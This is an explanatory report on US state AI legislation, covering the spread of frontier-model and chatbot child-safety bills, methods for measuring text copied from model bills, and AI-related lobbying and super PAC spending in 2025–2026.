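| | California SB 53 | Nebraska LB 1083, as introduced | Utah HB 286, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety plan | None | Large chatbot providers, with revenue of at least $25 million | Large frontier developers that run a popular chatbot |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable | Always reportable |
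| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle critical safety risks | All employees of the large companies covered | All employees of frontier developers |
| Who updates the definitions | A state department recommends changes | The attorney general can change them by rule | A state office recommends changes to the law |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, or $50,000 for chatbot providers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

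The child-safety wording is the best evidence of where the two bills came from. Both define a child safety risk as the risk that a chatbot will treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 53 has no similar definition. Two drafting offices are very unlikely to have written the same test independently in the same week, so either one state used the other's draft or both worked from a common source.

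Testimony in Nebraska suggests that the Nebraska and Utah bills share a source. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told a Nebraska committee on 9 February that he had worked with the two senators to develop LB 1083 (Nebraska Legislature, 2026). He had also registered as a lobbyist in Utah. Fiefia's announcement of the Utah bill, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, credits AI experts and child-safety groups with extensive input, but its opening description of the bill does not name the Secure AI Project.

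The rule on definitions also shows the group's influence. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general change who counted as a large developer, and the Secure AI Project and its allies praised this power in their letter of support. California's final text lets a state department only recommend changes. Nebraska's LB 1083 again gave the power to the attorney general. A senator asked Storer whether that would be an unconstitutional transfer of authority, and she replied that it applied to only a few terms.

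Storer was open about borrowing from other states. When a colleague said he liked copying them where it made sense, she answered that there was "no need to reinvent the wheel".

### What a lobbyist's registration shows

Critics have paid more attention to the timing of the groups' lobbying than to the text of the bills. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other in early January, shortly before Storer introduced her bill. In Tennessee, both groups registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a bill requiring safety plans. In Utah, the groups registered in the months before Fiefia introduced his bill, and Encode gave his campaign $10,000 on 14 January.

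The order of events would look the same whether or not the groups started the bills. Nebraska requires lobbyists to register before they do any lobbying, under a rule reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A group therefore has to register first whether it approaches a senator with a draft or a senator asks it for help.

The legislative calendar makes the timing of a lobbyist's hiring even less informative. Nebraska senators can introduce bills only in the first ten legislative days of a session, which fall in January. A group that hires a lobbyist for the new session will therefore seem to have done so just before the bill it supports was introduced, regardless of who thought of the bill.

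Work on LB 1083 must have started before the law firm's January contracts, because the bill runs to more than a dozen pages and contains a child-safety scheme that California's law lacks. Doris's registration in Utah in October 2025 fits a drafting role better than those contracts do. It came about three months before Fiefia's bill and within weeks of SB 53's signing, when the groups had a finished text to offer.

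Registration shows that the groups expected to work on legislation in these states and were willing to pay for it. In Nebraska they spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. The campaign donation is also ambiguous, since it may have encouraged Fiefia or rewarded him for something he had already decided to do. He was running for the state Senate and did not respond to the paper's questions.

The Secure AI Project told the Washington Examiner that it gets a lot of "inbound interest" from elected officials who want to support AI safety legislation. This is compatible with Doris's testimony, because a senator can ask for a bill and a non-profit can write most of it. The first emails between the senators and the groups would show who approached whom, but the testimony and the shared text make it fairly clear that the Secure AI Project helped write the Nebraska bill.

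### Donors and staff

The Washington Examiner presents the campaigns as the work of the political left. In 2023 Revanur said that Encode's main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder and liberal donor Pierre Omidyar. The Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* adds that in 2024 Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of Omidyar's network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, run by two major Democratic donors. Several Encode staff have worked for Democrats, including one who worked for Wiener.

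The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main philanthropic vehicle of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and another large Democratic donor. Howie Lempel, whom the paper also describes as the project's policy director, also worked at Open Philanthropy.

Encode answers that it is nonpartisan and works with anyone who shares its aims. It points out that it supported the Trump administration and Senator Ted Cruz on the Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes. The Secure AI Project cites a poll in which 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats favoured Utah's bill.

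The two groups commissioned that polling themselves, and it is easy to say yes when asked whether AI companies should have to disclose safety plans, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The general point is still sound, since independent polls also find majorities of both parties worried about how fast AI is developing.

The donors matter because they fund AI safety, not for the reason critics give. Moskovitz's organisation is a major funder of that work, which has its own aims and is not simply a branch of the Democratic Party. A legislator who gets help from the Secure AI Project should expect a bill that puts catastrophic risk near the centre, as LB 1083 did. Nebraska witnesses who supported the bill included the Nebraska Family Alliance, the state's Catholic Conference and the attorney general's office. The Catholic Conference's representative said it was there mainly for the child-protection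 part. That suggests child protection won over the bill's conservative allies, and that the bill would lose its frontier rules because those allies cared less about them.

### Three failures in Republican states

Utah's bill was the first to fail. The White House opposed it, and on 6 March the state House filed it with the bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker.

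Nobody testified against Nebraska's LB 1083 at its hearing, but the technology industry preferred another bill. Nebraska Public Media's *Legislative committee hears proposals to regulate AI chatbots* reports that Google and the state's technology association supported LB 1185, a narrower bill on chatbots and minors by Senator Eliot Bostar. The trade group CCIA (2026) also preferred LB 1185, objecting that LB 1083 required a single plan for frontier safety and child safety, though the two need quite different rules. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, and Utah's bill avoided the problem by requiring two plans.

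The committee replaced the entire text of LB 1083 before approving it by 7 votes to 0. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) explains that the new text came from another senator's chatbot bill. That text would have required chatbot companies to put users' interests above their own profit, kept minors away from human-like chatbots, and let users sue for up to $10,000 per incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article about White House pressure on the bill, describes the amendment as a narrowing. The amendment covered a narrower subject, but it was much tougher on the companies it covered than Senator Storer's original bill, which let only the attorney general enforce its safety duties.

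Neither version passed. On 14 April the governor signed LB 525, which contains a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, the same title as the bill Google had supported. Three days later the legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083*. Storer has since proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI and public safety.

Tennessee's bill got furthest. Its Senate sponsor, Republican Ken Yager, told a committee in April that he had amended it after a phone call with the White House and that it now regulated "only chatbots". Doris defended the amended bill before a state advisory council, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). He argued that it fell within the administration's exceptions for state laws on child safety. The House passed its version on 16 April, but the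 Senate did not. *Research Plan* (2026) by TACIR, a state commission on relations between levels of government, confirms that the bill failed. Legislators instead ordered studies on AI safety and banned chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

Child safety provisions attracted Republican sponsors and sympathetic witnesses to these bills. But the provisions also made it easy for legislators to compromise by keeping the parts about children and dropping the parts about catastrophes.

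### Illinois adds audits

Illinois, which Democrats control, passed the strongest frontier law, SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Every House member who voted supported the bill, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, helped shape the bill, and Encode claims a part in passing it.

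Illinois's frontier AI law follows the definitions and thresholds of California's law and New York's amended one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. The law also stops Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI.

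Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. Wisor himself pointed out that a company could do everything it had promised and still release a dangerous model. TechNet's representative raised the opposite concern, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist. Both points can be right, since an auditor can easily confirm that a company ran a test on a certain date but would struggle to decide whether it had "assessed" a risk properly.

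As of early December 2026, the Illinois law is untested in practice. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Connecticut adopted only one part of California's approach. Babwah Brennen reports that its 2026 legislation protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but requires no risk assessments, incident reports or audits. Democrats control the governorship and both legislative chambers in Connecticut, Illinois, New York and California, and no Republican-led state had passed a law on frontier models by mid-2026.

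### Why AI companies came round

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

The large AI developers did not agree on SB 53 either. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. That month's official list of supporters and opponents includes none of the other large developers, but the opponents include trade groups such as TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce. The New Republic reports that during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, an Encode lawyer who had worked on the bill, for all documents about SB 53 and its possible effect on the company.

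By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could pass matching laws and "help create a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI, which had opposed a state frontier bill two years earlier, was now recommending that states coordinate theirs.

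The bills had changed more than the companies had. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing some models, while SB 53 mostly requires large developers to do in public what they had already promised to do. SB 53's sponsors told legislators that it demanded little compared with what companies already did voluntarily. Such a law adds little burden for an established developer and holds careless competitors to the same practices.

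The companies also had fewer alternatives because Congress had passed no law on frontier models and the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state ones. In practice, they could choose only between similar state laws and different ones. Similar laws are cheaper to follow, which is also the reason Workday gave for offering its template to several states.

Illinois is a harder case because SB 1047 also called for audits. But the Illinois auditors can only check whether a company follows its own plan. Wisor would eventually like outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release. That would be much closer to SB 1047, and a bill that required it would show how far the companies' support goes.

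## How much bill text is copied

Nebraska's and Utah's frontier AI bills repeat one clause of California's SB 53 almost word for word. States introduce more than a thousand AI bills a year, too many to compare by hand, so researchers use software to look for text reuse, meaning wording that two documents share. How much copying they find depends on how they measure similarity and how similar two passages must be to count as copied.

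### Scoring one sentence

The best evidence on AI bills comes from *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The researchers used RapidFuzz, a free program that scores how alike two texts are, to compare bills with templates. The score depends on how many characters someone would have to delete and insert to turn one text into the other.

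Suppose a model bill contains the first of these invented sentences, and a legislator's bill contains the second:

- An employer shall not reject an applicant based partly on an automated score.
- An employer shall not reject an applicant based solely on an automated score.

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Each sentence has 77 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, which makes 154 together.
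2. Turning "partly" into "solely" means deleting four letters and inserting four others, or eight edits.
3. Eight edits divided by 154 characters is 5.2%, so the sentences are 94.8% similar.

Pham and colleagues treated two sentences as highly similar at 80% or above, so this pair easily qualifies. But the bill bans much less than the model does. The model bans any use of the software's score in a rejection, while the bill lets an employer rely on the score as long as something else also counts.

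The researchers used a version of the score called the partial ratio, which compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one, so extra words before or after that stretch don't lower the score. If the bill kept "partly" but continued "unless a manager approves", the model's sentence would still score 99%, even though the exception removes most of the protection.

A paraphrase can keep a bill's policy while changing its wording. "No employer may turn down a candidate even partly because of a computer's rating" imposes nearly the same ban as the model bill but scores well under 80%. The method finds shared wording, so someone still has to read the bills to see whether they share a policy.

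### Twenty-five matches in 1,804 bills

Pham and colleagues collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, 240 of them federal and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C. They compared each bill with Workday's draft, the Lawyers' Committee's Online Civil Rights Act and ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act. They ignored sentences of fewer than ten words and counted a match when at least ten sentences of a model text scored 80% or more for similarity to the bill.

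| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | State bills only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 7 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 20 |

The 25 matches equal 1.4% of the bills, or 1.3% for state bills alone. The number of separate bills could be slightly lower, because a bill that resembles two of the templates counts twice. Removing the matching bills would barely change the yearly totals, so the three templates explain almost none of the rise in AI bills.

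The Workday and Lawyers' Committee models matter more for the kind of bill they were written for. Most AI bills deal with other subjects, such as deepfakes or study committees. The study groups 319 bills under consumer protection and rules for AI systems. If all 21 matches with the two models belong in that group, they make up about 7% of it.

The Lawyers' Committee wrote its model bill for Congress, and five federal bills match it. The closest is the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the model almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its part on data security. Seven state bills, from Illinois, New York, Massachusetts and Washington, also match it, so the committee's text may have had some influence in the states too.

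The number of bills matching the Workday template fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The 2025 data stop in mid-April, but the drop is probably real, because most legislatures had opened by then and the total number of AI bills was rising fast. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition to the template may have contributed. Legislators may also have turned to Colorado's law, passed in May 2024, as a tested text to borrow from. There are too few bills to tell these explanations apart.

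### What the count misses

The study largely confirmed The Record's findings on Workday's template and added Oklahoma's HB 3835. But it did not count Connecticut's SB 2, although The Record had found that key passages of that bill matched the template almost word for word. This omission is serious because Colorado's 2024 law grew out of the Connecticut bill.

Two of the study's choices may explain it. Pham and colleagues read only the latest version of each bill, and Connecticut's Senate had cut SB 2 down before passing it. Pham and colleagues also shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to an average of 23% of their length, keeping the opening and the text around AI-related keywords. SB 2 was originally 37 pages, so it was probably one of these.

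Even without these problems, a ten-sentence rule misses bills that copy only a template's main restriction. For example, a legislator could paste Workday's disputed "controlling factor" clause into an otherwise original bill, and only one sentence would match.

The rule can also be too loose. Ten sentences are a small part of a long model bill like the Online Civil Rights Act, and longer bills have more standard definitions that might match by chance. Pham and colleagues used the same threshold for all three model bills to keep the comparison consistent. The share of each model bill's text that matched would have been a useful second measure.

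The bigger gap is that the study used only one of ALEC's seven model bills on AI, and no texts from unions, child-safety groups or AI safety groups, all of which have helped to write bills. The data end before ALEC approved its Right to Compute Act and before much of the other groups' work, including the chatbot and frontier bills of 2026. The 1.4% is therefore a minimum for copying from private groups, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is.

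Older matching methods struggle when a drafter reorders or rewords a passage, as Kim, Griggs and colleagues point out in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021). To catch such paraphrases, they had people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from bills in Congress into five levels of similarity, from "identical" to "unrelated", and trained language models to do the same.

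Their annotators found partial borrowing hard to judge. Two annotators were enough to settle 757 of the 801 identical pairs, but only 155 of the 300 pairs that shared less than half their text. If trained readers disagree this often about what counts as borrowing, any single percentage for copying in AI bills will depend on the cut-off chosen.

One way round this is to report several cut-offs. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) does so for state guidance to schools, which spreads in a similar way to legislation. It counts exact matches of five, eight and ten words, and separately counts sentences with nearly the same meaning. Its examples include wording that guidance from West Virginia and Utah shares with a template from TeachAI, an education initiative.

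### Who copied whom

A match between a bill and a model bill doesn't show which was written first. Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee's model date from 2023, but the committee didn't publish the model until that December, when most legislatures had finished for the year. The model drew on earlier proposals such as California's AB 331, so some of the matching bills may be its sources, or may have borrowed from the same proposals.

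A bill's date can also make its wording look older than it is. The researchers read only the latest version of each bill, so a 2023 bill in a two-year session could contain wording that its author added in 2024.

The ALEC matches have the same problem. ALEC finalised its model in August 2024, after most of that year's sessions had ended, so the two bills from 2024 may well be older than the final text. One of the four matches is from Utah, which had created an AI learning laboratory before ALEC recommended one.

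Three Workday matches also date from 2023, and nobody outside the company seems to know when it wrote its draft. Pham and colleagues say they can't tell whether Workday shared the draft early or took wording from those bills. In total, nine of the 25 matched bills may have come before the model bill.

### The 2019 investigation

The largest search for copied bills, which covered every subject, was *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. It compared more than 2,100 model bills with nearly 1 million bills that legislators introduced between 2010 and October 2018.

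According to the Center for Public Integrity, the software compared a bill with a model bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns". It then reduced each word to its root, so that "walked" and "walking" matched, and looked for strings of six or more words that appeared in both. Each pair got up to 100 points, based on the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. The reporters counted only bills with 80 points or more. This 80-point cutoff is a different test from the 80% in the ACLU and Brown study.

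The reporters found more than 10,000 copied bills, of which more than 2,100 became law. Nearly 2,900 of the copies came from ALEC's model bills, and more than 600 of those became law. They estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably copies, though these contained less of the original text.

About 1% of all bills were near-complete copies, or 2% with the weaker cases. The share for AI bills was similar, at 1.4%, but Pham and colleagues used only three templates, while the reporters used more than 2,100. AI bills therefore seem to depend on templates at least as much as bills in general. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and the reporters' million bills include many routine measures that nobody would write a template for.

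ALEC's own count also suggests that text matching misses many bills based on its models. ALEC has claimed that its members introduce more than 1,000 of these bills a year, while the reporters found about 330. ALEC has a reason to exaggerate its reach, and the reporters would not have caught a bill that used its ideas in new words. Both probably contribute to the gap.

Sponsors can't always say where a bill's text came from. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half said they knew the text came from a model bill. Twenty said they didn't know the source or had written at least part of the text themselves. Five insisted the bill was their own work, although several passages matched a model bill almost word for word. Representative Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania sponsored 72 copied bills, mostly as a co-sponsor, after reading short memos that did not say who wrote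 the bills.

### Copying from other states' laws

The investigation's top source was the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan body that circulates examples of state laws. More than 4,300 bills matched its texts. Many of those bills probably copy a law that another state had already passed, which is a more ordinary practice than taking a lobbyist's draft. Michael Watson, a Mississippi senator, told the reporters that he asks the legislature's lawyers for "boilerplate language" from states that have already acted, so that they can pull in "the good pieces".

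For AI bills, the evidence of this kind of copying comes from individual cases, such as the bills modelled on Colorado's 2024 law and the frontier bills that borrow from California's. An unsuccessful bill can spread too. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in 2025 that roughly a dozen states had passed or were considering bills similar to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's California proposal on automated decisions, which never became law. KQED did not base this comparison on matching sentences, though, and similar bills may not share any text.

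The ACLU and Brown study used software to sort bills into topics by the words they use, and two of the topics concern automated decisions. The most typical words in one are "risk", "high", "deployer" and "developer", which is the vocabulary of Colorado's law. Its example bills include 2025 proposals from Georgia, Maryland, Iowa and Vermont. Typical words in the other include "decision", "automate" and "tool", and its examples include the Oklahoma bill that matched Workday's draft. Drafters may have moved from Workday's wording to Colorado's, but shared vocabulary is much weaker evidence than shared sentences.

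No one can cleanly separate copying a law from copying a private template. A Georgia legislator who copied Colorado's law could have picked up some of Workday's ideas, by way of the Connecticut bill, without hearing from the company.

Text can also move from state laws into model bills. Florida passed its "Stand Your Ground" self-defence law in 2005, and months later ALEC turned it into a model for other states. ALEC's Right to Compute Act also followed Montana's.

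Comparing every AI bill with every other would show much more of this. For 1,804 bills, that would take about 1.6 million comparisons, a small number next to the 2019 project. The Center for Public Integrity did something similar with a second tool, which found common language in about 60,000 bills and helped reporters discover templates they hadn't known about, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Copy, Paste, Legislate*. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI bills. Together with introduction dates, it could show whether legislators copy California's and Colorado's laws more often than any group's template.

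### Drafting bills with AI

Legislators can also get bill text from chatbots. Early in 2023, Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models, including ChatGPT itself. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), he approved of the practice as long as people were open about it. That November, a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that the council had passed a law written entirely by ChatGPT from his 49-word prompt.

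Lawmakers' more recent use of AI is less of a stunt. Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative, said she uses language models to research other states' laws, check draft clauses and suggest revisions (McQue, *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*). One search turned up a California law on personal data held by state agencies. Priestley contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation about it, then introduced a Vermont bill based on it and was open about the source.

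Priestley also mentions that Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff. Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators with so little help relied most on ALEC's model bills. A chatbot can now supply ideas and drafts for any cause, which may weaken ALEC's advantage, though it can't replace ALEC's contacts and expert witnesses.

Easier drafting could raise the number of bills, but someone still has to check them. In Congress, the House Office of Legislative Counsel does this work. It had 78 lawyers in 2025 and prepared 30,494 bills in the previous two years, almost three for each one that members introduced. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which an adviser to the office said that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch. If state drafting offices have the same experience,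 AI may lead to more drafts but not many more bills.

Chatbots also can't explain much of the surge in AI bills. They make it easier to write a bill on any subject, so on their own they would have increased bills on roads and taxes just as much.

Chatbots could have a larger effect on text comparison. A lobbyist who wants to hide a template can ask a chatbot to reword every sentence without changing the duties in the bill, and the result would probably score below 80%. Software could also report copying where no person had copied anything, because two legislators who have never met could ask the same chatbot for the same bill and get similar sentences. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that these systems learn from existing laws, so they may push new bills towards old wording.

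Nobody seems to have measured how many state bills contain AI-written text, but researchers have measured it in documents from the British and Swedish parliaments. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a program on older parliamentary documents and AI-generated versions of them. When they ran it on recent documents, they found that undisclosed AI use had risen steadily since 2022. State bills would be harder to test, because drafting offices rewrite them in a standard legal style that may erase the signs of AI writing.

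California may try to limit the use of AI in lawmaking. Maggy Krell, a member of the state Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026, according to WXXI News' *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). The article describes the amendment both as a ban on AI replacing human decisions in lawmaking and as a ban on using AI to draft legislation. Priestley, who asks a chatbot for research and wording but has another person review the result, would comply with the first ban but might break the second.

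## Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby on AI bills often want legislators to delete text. Software that finds sentences copied from templates cannot detect text removed at a lobbyist's request. The public evidence of these efforts is in lobbying registers and campaign-finance filings, which show who tried to influence legislators and sometimes how much they spent.

### One entry in a register

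The simplest lobbying registers only match lobbyists with their clients. The Colorado Secretary of State's 1,341-page *Lobbyists and their Clients Directory* (2025), for example, shows who lobbies for a technology company, but not whether the work concerns AI or taxes.

Colorado also has lobbyists declare a position on each bill. Colorado Capitol Watch, a bill-tracking service, lists at least 67 such entries for a 2025 AI safety bill. Number 61 has five parts:

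- *Billen, Adam.* This is the lobbyist. He works for Encode, the AI safety group, so Encode used its own staff here and not a local firm.
- *Encode AI Corporation.* This is the client.
- *Supporting.* This is the client's position. Other lobbyists are "opposing", "monitoring" or "amending", which means they want changes.
- *02/25/2025.* This is the start date.
- *05/13/2025.* This is the end date.

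The entry doesn't show what Encode spent, whom Billen met or which clause he cared about. Some dates in these records probably follow reporting periods rather than the lobbying itself. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces several entries on Colorado's 2024 AI law that run until 30 June, six weeks after the governor signed the law.

Counting entries also overstates the number of organisations. On the 2025 bill, Encode, TechNet and TikTok each have at least three entries, and one official of the state's Department of Law appears twice with no position.

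Declared lobbying positions also need careful interpretation. The American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch, the home-security company ADT and a teachers' union all declared that they were "amending" the 2024 bill, though a civil liberties group and a security company probably wanted opposite changes. Letters to legislators can show which changes a group wanted. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, sent Colorado's legislature a list of specific changes to the 2024 bill and recommended its own method for assessing the risk of bias.

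Other states' records have better information about spending. California's filings let reporters add up what a company spent on lobbying in a year, but the descriptions can be vague. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence", which doesn't show how much of the money went towards AI bills. New York's records include lobbying contracts, one of which provides for "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising petitions.

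A company can also work through a group that doesn't carry its name. In 2025 Google organised opposition to a California privacy bill, AB 566, through the Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group it helps fund. The Markup (2025) reports that the bill's author didn't know about Google's email campaign until a reporter asked him.

### Who lobbies, and for how much

Nobody seems to have counted the organisations that lobby on AI across all fifty states, and lobbying registers that omit the bill or subject would make that hard. At the federal level, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* searched disclosures for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres and found more than 3,500 lobbyists in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The nearest equivalent for a state is Business Law Today's figure of more than 150 lobbyists when Colorado legislators considered four bills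 on the state's AI law in August 2025.

California has the best data on spending. These are CalMatters' figures for 2025:

| Organisation | Spending on lobbying or advocacy in California |
|---|---|
| Meta | at least $4.6 million |
| Google | over $3.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | $300,000 |
| Anthropic | over $200,000 |
| TechEquity, a non-profit that favours AI rules | nearly $200,000 |
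| OpenAI | over $155,000 |

The figures cover everything each organisation lobbied on, not just AI. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, also invests in cryptocurrency. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reports that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. CalMatters gives about the same total for all of the company's California lobbying that year, so Anthropic probably spent less than that on SB 53 alone.

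Meta spent about 23 times as much as TechEquity. Meta's spending was still small for the state, where organisations of all kinds spent a record $540 million on lobbying in 2024 (CalMatters, 2025). Google had spent much more than Meta, $10 million in 2024, to defeat AI rules and a bill to fund journalism.

CalMatters puts political spending by AI and cryptocurrency companies in 2025 at $39 million, more than $25 million of which was Meta's contributions to political committees. The total also includes behested payments, which companies make to non-profits at a politician's request. Meta made 34 of these, worth $1,245,000. Google made one, for $10,000, in June 2025 at the request of Scott Wiener, who was then working on SB 53. Governor Newsom's spokesman said such payments do not influence state decisions.

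There is no comparable total for New York. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that a handful of large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy there since 2023. The best figures are for the American Innovators Network, a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms for 2025. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act (New York's frontier-model bill) and other bills. Google showed the RAISE Act ads more than 6 million times.

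Trade associations often oppose bills while companies in their industry take no public position. In Colorado in 2025, TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association opposed the safety bill, while Apple and TikTok were only monitoring it. United Airlines, however, did declare its opposition. In New York, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, asked the governor to veto the RAISE Act. The register does not show whether a company is silent because it has no view, because other members of its association disagree, or because the association is already arguing its case.

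Supporters of AI rules often outnumber opponents in written submissions. San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators on the RAISE Act, 73 of which backed it. Letters take little effort to write, though, and the count does not show which side met the governor's staff more often.

### The safety groups' money

Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, an amount the Washington Examiner calls considerable for a state campaign. There seems to be no comparable figure for Google or the other companies that lobbied there.

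The American Innovators Network's New York contracts and the safety groups' Nebraska spending both come to about $20,000 a month, although New York has ten times as many people. This comparison is rough. The Nebraska figure covers the busiest part of the session, so the groups' average over the whole year was probably lower. The New York figure excludes the network's advertisements.

Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia, author of Utah's frontier bill. Meta gave 20 California legislators up to $5,900 each, but it gave far more to committees. The safety groups were large spenders in small Republican states, where the industry's spending is mostly unknown, and there is no sign that they spent nearly as much as Meta or Google in California.

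Both sides also lobby the public. Encode sent the results of its Utah poll in mass text messages that asked voters to press their representatives. In New York, the American Innovators Network sent text messages warning that the RAISE Act would destroy jobs.

### Two national networks

Companies and their executives can also spend on elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026.

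Leading the Future started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. It backs Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

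Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, also has an arm for each party. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't allow the non-profit to spend Anthropic's money on elections. This restriction has limited effect, because a gift that pays for other work leaves the group free to spend other donations on elections.

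The totals for these networks vary widely because they measure different things. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the main committee raised just over $50 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The rest may be pledges or money that went to affiliated groups. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign-finance rules, found in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that don't disclose their donors.

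AI super PACs spent much less than that on particular races, $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to a tracker cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

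Campaign advertisements funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", the movement that supports President Trump. In Texas, another advertisement called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

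### Alex Bores and the midterm results

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost narrowly to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

Both sides did poorly. Bores lost despite having almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Leading the Future opposed Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also supports regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. Calvin is on Bores's side, and he may be leaving out the effect of $15 million in advertising that supported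 Bores.

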